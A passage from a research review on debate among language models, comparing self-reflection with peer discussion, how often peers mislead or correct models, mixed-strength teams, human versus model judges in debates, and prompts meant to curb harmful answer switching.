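| First answers only | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Their own earlier answer | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers as well | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning as well | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Peers' reasoning made the individual copies more accurate, but their majority vote was right exactly as often as after self-reflection. The majority was right only with peers' reasoning on 107 questions and only with self-reflection on another 107. Sharing full reasoning used 57% more tokens than self-reflection.

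Individual accuracy can rise without improving the vote if dissenting copies join a majority that is already right. The paper's totals imply that the vote was right on about 42% of disputed questions at first and about 47% after either self-reflection or full reasoning. The individual copies' accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so they were largely catching up with the vote.

The tie does not rule out a small benefit. The confidence interval for the difference in the vote's accuracy is ±0.59 percentage points over all 4,900 questions, or about ±2.8 points over the disputed questions, the only ones peers could affect. The debate also had only one round, and its participants were copies of one model with much the same knowledge.

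### Misleading and correcting

In June 2026, Qu and colleagues found that peers mislead models more easily than they correct them. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the harmful revision rate rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six gave the right answer, the beneficial revision rate rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

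Hao and colleagues found the opposite after adjusting for how many peers supported each copy's first answer. The adjustment matters because, among wrong copies that kept their answer in self-reflection, 49% had no peer with the right answer and only 11% faced a majority for it. They therefore compared right copies with wrong copies that had at least one right peer, and weighted the results so that both groups had the same levels of support. When the copies saw only answers, 24.4% of the right copies switched to a peer's wrong answer and 33.1% of the wrong copies switched to the right answer. When they also saw reasoning, the rates rose to 32.1% and 40.4%.

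The rates before weighting show that the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest.

| Peers who shared the copy's answer | Right to wrong, answers only | Wrong to right, answers only | Right to wrong, with reasoning | Wrong to right, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of four | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| One | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| Two | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
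| Three | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |

A copy that stood alone was in the position most like that of the models in Qu and colleagues' study, and there the harmful rate was higher, as in their study. The positions weren't identical, because the peers of a lone wrong copy didn't necessarily all give the right answer.

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from Qu and colleagues' baseline, which gives the right answer three votes and every wrong answer at most one. Changing to six right peers adds three votes for the right answer, while changing to six wrong peers removes the baseline's three votes for it and gives one wrong answer five or six more. The increases of 47 and 19 points therefore result from a large change and a smaller one, and the final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer together.

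Qu and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The peers in their study gave answers without reasoning, and a wrong answer alone might make a model doubt itself, while a right one might not help it solve a question it had failed. The questions that a model first gets wrong are also harder than those it gets right. The second explanation seems stronger, because Hao and colleagues found more correction than harm even when peers gave no reasoning. Copies of the same model disagreed on every question in that study, so the questions were probably more even in difficulty.

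Simulated peers add to the problem of difficulty because they give the right answer to every question, including those the receiver cannot judge. A real copy of the model gives the right answer mostly when the question is within the model's ability, so another copy is more likely to recognize that answer as right.

The pooled rates also average over large differences between the four small models. Qwen2.5-7B followed almost any unanimous group, with a harmful rate of 95.5% and a beneficial rate of 98.2%. Gemma 2 9B followed few, with rates of 18.4% and 5.0%. For Mistral 7B, correct peers raised the beneficial rate by 15.5 points, while wrong peers raised the harmful rate by only 9.6 points.

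Larger models can be much harder to mislead on questions they know. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus on 14,055 cases that both had first answered correctly, most of which were not selected for being disputed. In each case, the models saw three simulated peers give the same wrong answer and one give the right answer. GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in 5.1% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.9%. The one correct peer may have helped, since a dissenter can make it easier to resist a majority.

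### Wrong majorities

Debate can improve on a vote only if it sometimes overturns a wrong majority. Hao and colleagues showed constructed answers from four peers to 250 copies that had first answered incorrectly, and varied how many of the peers were right. Accuracy was 5.6% with no right peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single right peer that gives only an answer therefore corrects few copies when the other three agree on a wrong one.

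*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tests debate between agents on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. The agents discuss one character at a time and then decide whether to revise their view of that character's role. Agents that started a discussion in a wrong majority ended with the right answer in 34.4% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0% for GPT-5 mini, but only 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one team. Agents that started in a right majority kept the right answer over 97% of the time. Some of that difference is desirable, since a right answer to a logic puzzle should survive scrutiny.

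The average agent's success rate nevertheless rose after the debate, from 35.3% to 77.1% on puzzles with four characters and from 22.7% to 44.9% on puzzles with eight. Wu and colleagues did not test agents that went through the characters again on their own, so the gains may come partly from working more slowly and in smaller steps. A second pass through all the characters had no significant additional effect.

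Another model also rated the soundness of the arguments. Agents that followed sound arguments usually ended with the right answer, while those that didn't were right much less often. This is partly true by definition, because a sound argument about a logic puzzle leads to the right answer.

### Weaker partners

Wynn and colleagues formed teams of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B, and compared each team's vote before debate with its vote after two rounds. The table shows six of their ten teams.

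| Team | Commonsense questions | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
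| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |

The standard errors are mostly between one and four points, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The clearest case of a weaker model misleading stronger ones is the team of two Llamas and a Mistral, which lost about seven or eight points on every benchmark. Its mathematics score after debate was slightly below the 76.4% of a single Llama. GPT-4o mini lost much less when paired with a Mistral.

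Debate lowered accuracy in all ten teams on commonsense questions and in seven on MMLU, but in only four on school mathematics. This fits the earlier finding that models resist errors best in work they can check, such as arithmetic.

Across the debates, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Wynn and colleagues had no self-reflection condition, so they can't show how many of these changes the peers caused. Telling the models they would earn a payoff for each correct answer did not significantly reduce harmful revisions and in many cases increased them.

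### Debates that corrected more than they corrupted

Vamosi and Forkert's debates about cause and effect, described earlier, gave much better results. One of two reasoning models answered first, and the other looked for flaws in its response. If they disagreed, the first model could defend or revise its answer, and the second then had a final turn. After debate, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3-32B and from 78.0% to 87.5% for a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size. Both gained most on the hardest questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. On these, Qwen3 rose from 71.5% to 80.4% and DeepSeek-R1 from 67.9% to 80.0%.

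To produce these results, the two models together must have picked out the right answer more often than either did alone. If DeepSeek-R1 had always adopted the answers of Qwen3, the stronger model, it would have reached only about 84%, and Qwen3 would have gained nothing.

Several features of this debate make that easier. The questions have only two possible answers, so whenever the models disagree, one of them is right. In almost half of Hao and colleagues' stable wrong copies, by contrast, no peer was right. The questions also have formal solutions that a model can check. The two models had different training, although the DeepSeek model was built on an earlier Qwen model. Finally, the second model was prompted to look for errors instead of merely considering another answer.

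Qwen3 may have corrected some answers because it reconsidered them after learning that another model disagreed, rather than because of the other model's arguments. The experiment had no condition in which a model reconsidered its answer alone. Over a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's debate responses had 100 characters or fewer, and some contained little more than "yes" or "no".

### Human and model judges

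In another kind of debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a separate judge decides. Researchers hope this will help people supervise models that know more than they do. In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, and another copy defended a false one, with three turns each. The judge chose between the statements before reading the debate and again afterwards.

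The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. People therefore seem to benefit from hearing both sides, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% they could get by guessing.

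Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The contrast in the paper's title is weaker than it sounds, because all five commercial models started at around 85% accuracy or higher and had much less room to improve than the human judges. They also remained well above the human judges after the debate. Carro and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by instructing models to hold false beliefs. With such a belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The human judges actually held their beliefs, while a model that keeps an assigned belief may only be following its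 instructions.

Discussion among the judges added little. Groups of people were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it. Weighting their separate votes by confidence gave 65.3% accuracy. Panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus, falling from 49.0% to 44.0%. In these panels, judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time and those in the majority 5.1%. When consensus was not required, the rates were 25.1% and 8.2%.

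Panels of seven judges from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, while seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested language models with up to 14 billion parameters as judges of answers. Letting three judges critique one another's verdicts lowered accuracy in every configuration tested, even though the judges had a reference solution to grade against.

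### What agreement is worth

Developers often treat agreement after a debate as a sign that the answer is right. Agreement between separate answers is some evidence that they are right. Judging from Hao and colleagues' totals, the first vote was right on roughly 85% of the questions on which all five copies agreed, compared with 42% of the disputed ones.

Agreement is weaker evidence when models reach it by reading each other's answers than when they reach it independently. In the earlier example of five independent models that are each right 60% of the time, a three-to-two majority has a 60% chance of being right, and a unanimous answer has an 88% chance. But if the vote starts at three to two and the other two models join the majority only because it is larger, the chance is still 60%, so anyone who sees only the final five-to-zero vote would be far too confident.

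Bertalanič and Fortuna measured agreement and accuracy in debates between ten copies of a small model. Agreement is the share of copies that gave the most common answer. The table compares debate with a control in which the copies revised their answers alone.

| Benchmark and model | Agreement, alone | Agreement, debate | Vote right, alone | Vote right, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 83.5% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
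| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 55.2% | 42.3% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5% | 67.6% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7% | 90.1% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| MMLU, Ministral 3 8B | 84.1% | 83.5% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 64.0% | 79.6% | 47.7% | 45.0% |

For Qwen and Llama, debate raised agreement by 8 to 21 points but did not make the vote more accurate. Ministral's copies did not converge this way. On GSM-Hard, they abandoned 70% of their right answers from one round to the next and agreed less than they did alone. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone. Longer excerpts might have helped, because the copies saw only about 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning and may have missed useful steps.

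In many debates, at least one model gave the right answer but the vote chose a wrong one. At least one Ministral copy was right at the end of the debate on 81.0% of the MMLU questions, while the vote was right on 62.0%. That gap overstates how much better debating could improve the result, because ten guesses at a four-option question will often include the right answer by luck.

Peers can also produce agreement among models that were all initially wrong. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed to it. These changes don't affect accuracy, but they make separate mistakes look like a shared conclusion.

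### Suppressing peer influence

One way to keep peers from misleading models is to make the models harder to influence. Hao and colleagues wrote a prompt telling copies not to switch "merely because other agents selected a different option" and to change only for a concrete reason. They first tried it on copies that were right and had kept their answer in self-reflection. Among the fifth of these copies most at risk of being misled, the prompt reduced harmful changes from 52.7% to 39.1% and raised accuracy from 42.5% to 57.1%. But a real system can't select copies this way, because that requires knowing which ones are right.

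The researchers then chose copies using only information a real system would have, such as their confidence and how many peers disagreed with them. Among the 20% of copies most likely to switch, the prompt reduced harmful changes by 1.4 percentage points, beneficial changes by 2.1 and changes between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, with a confidence interval from −3.5 to 2.0.

The selection failed because its predictions were more accurate about which copies would switch than about which switches would do harm. Given one copy that switched to a peer's answer and one that didn't, the prediction ranked the switcher higher 80% of the time. For a separate prediction of harmful switches, the figure was only 66%. A copy that is alone in its answer is likely to switch whether it is right or wrong, so discouraging it from switching prevents both errors and corrections.

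Qu and colleagues found the same problem with two general prompts. Asking models to reason step by step reduced harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5% when peers were unanimously wrong, but also made models less likely to accept correct answers. Asking them to reflect after seeing the peers' answers reduced harmful revision to 41.2%, but also reduced beneficial revision from 52.7% to 33.4% when peers were unanimously right. When reflecting, models often just returned to their first answer. They did so more often after a harmful change than after a beneficial one, but reflection still undid many corrections.
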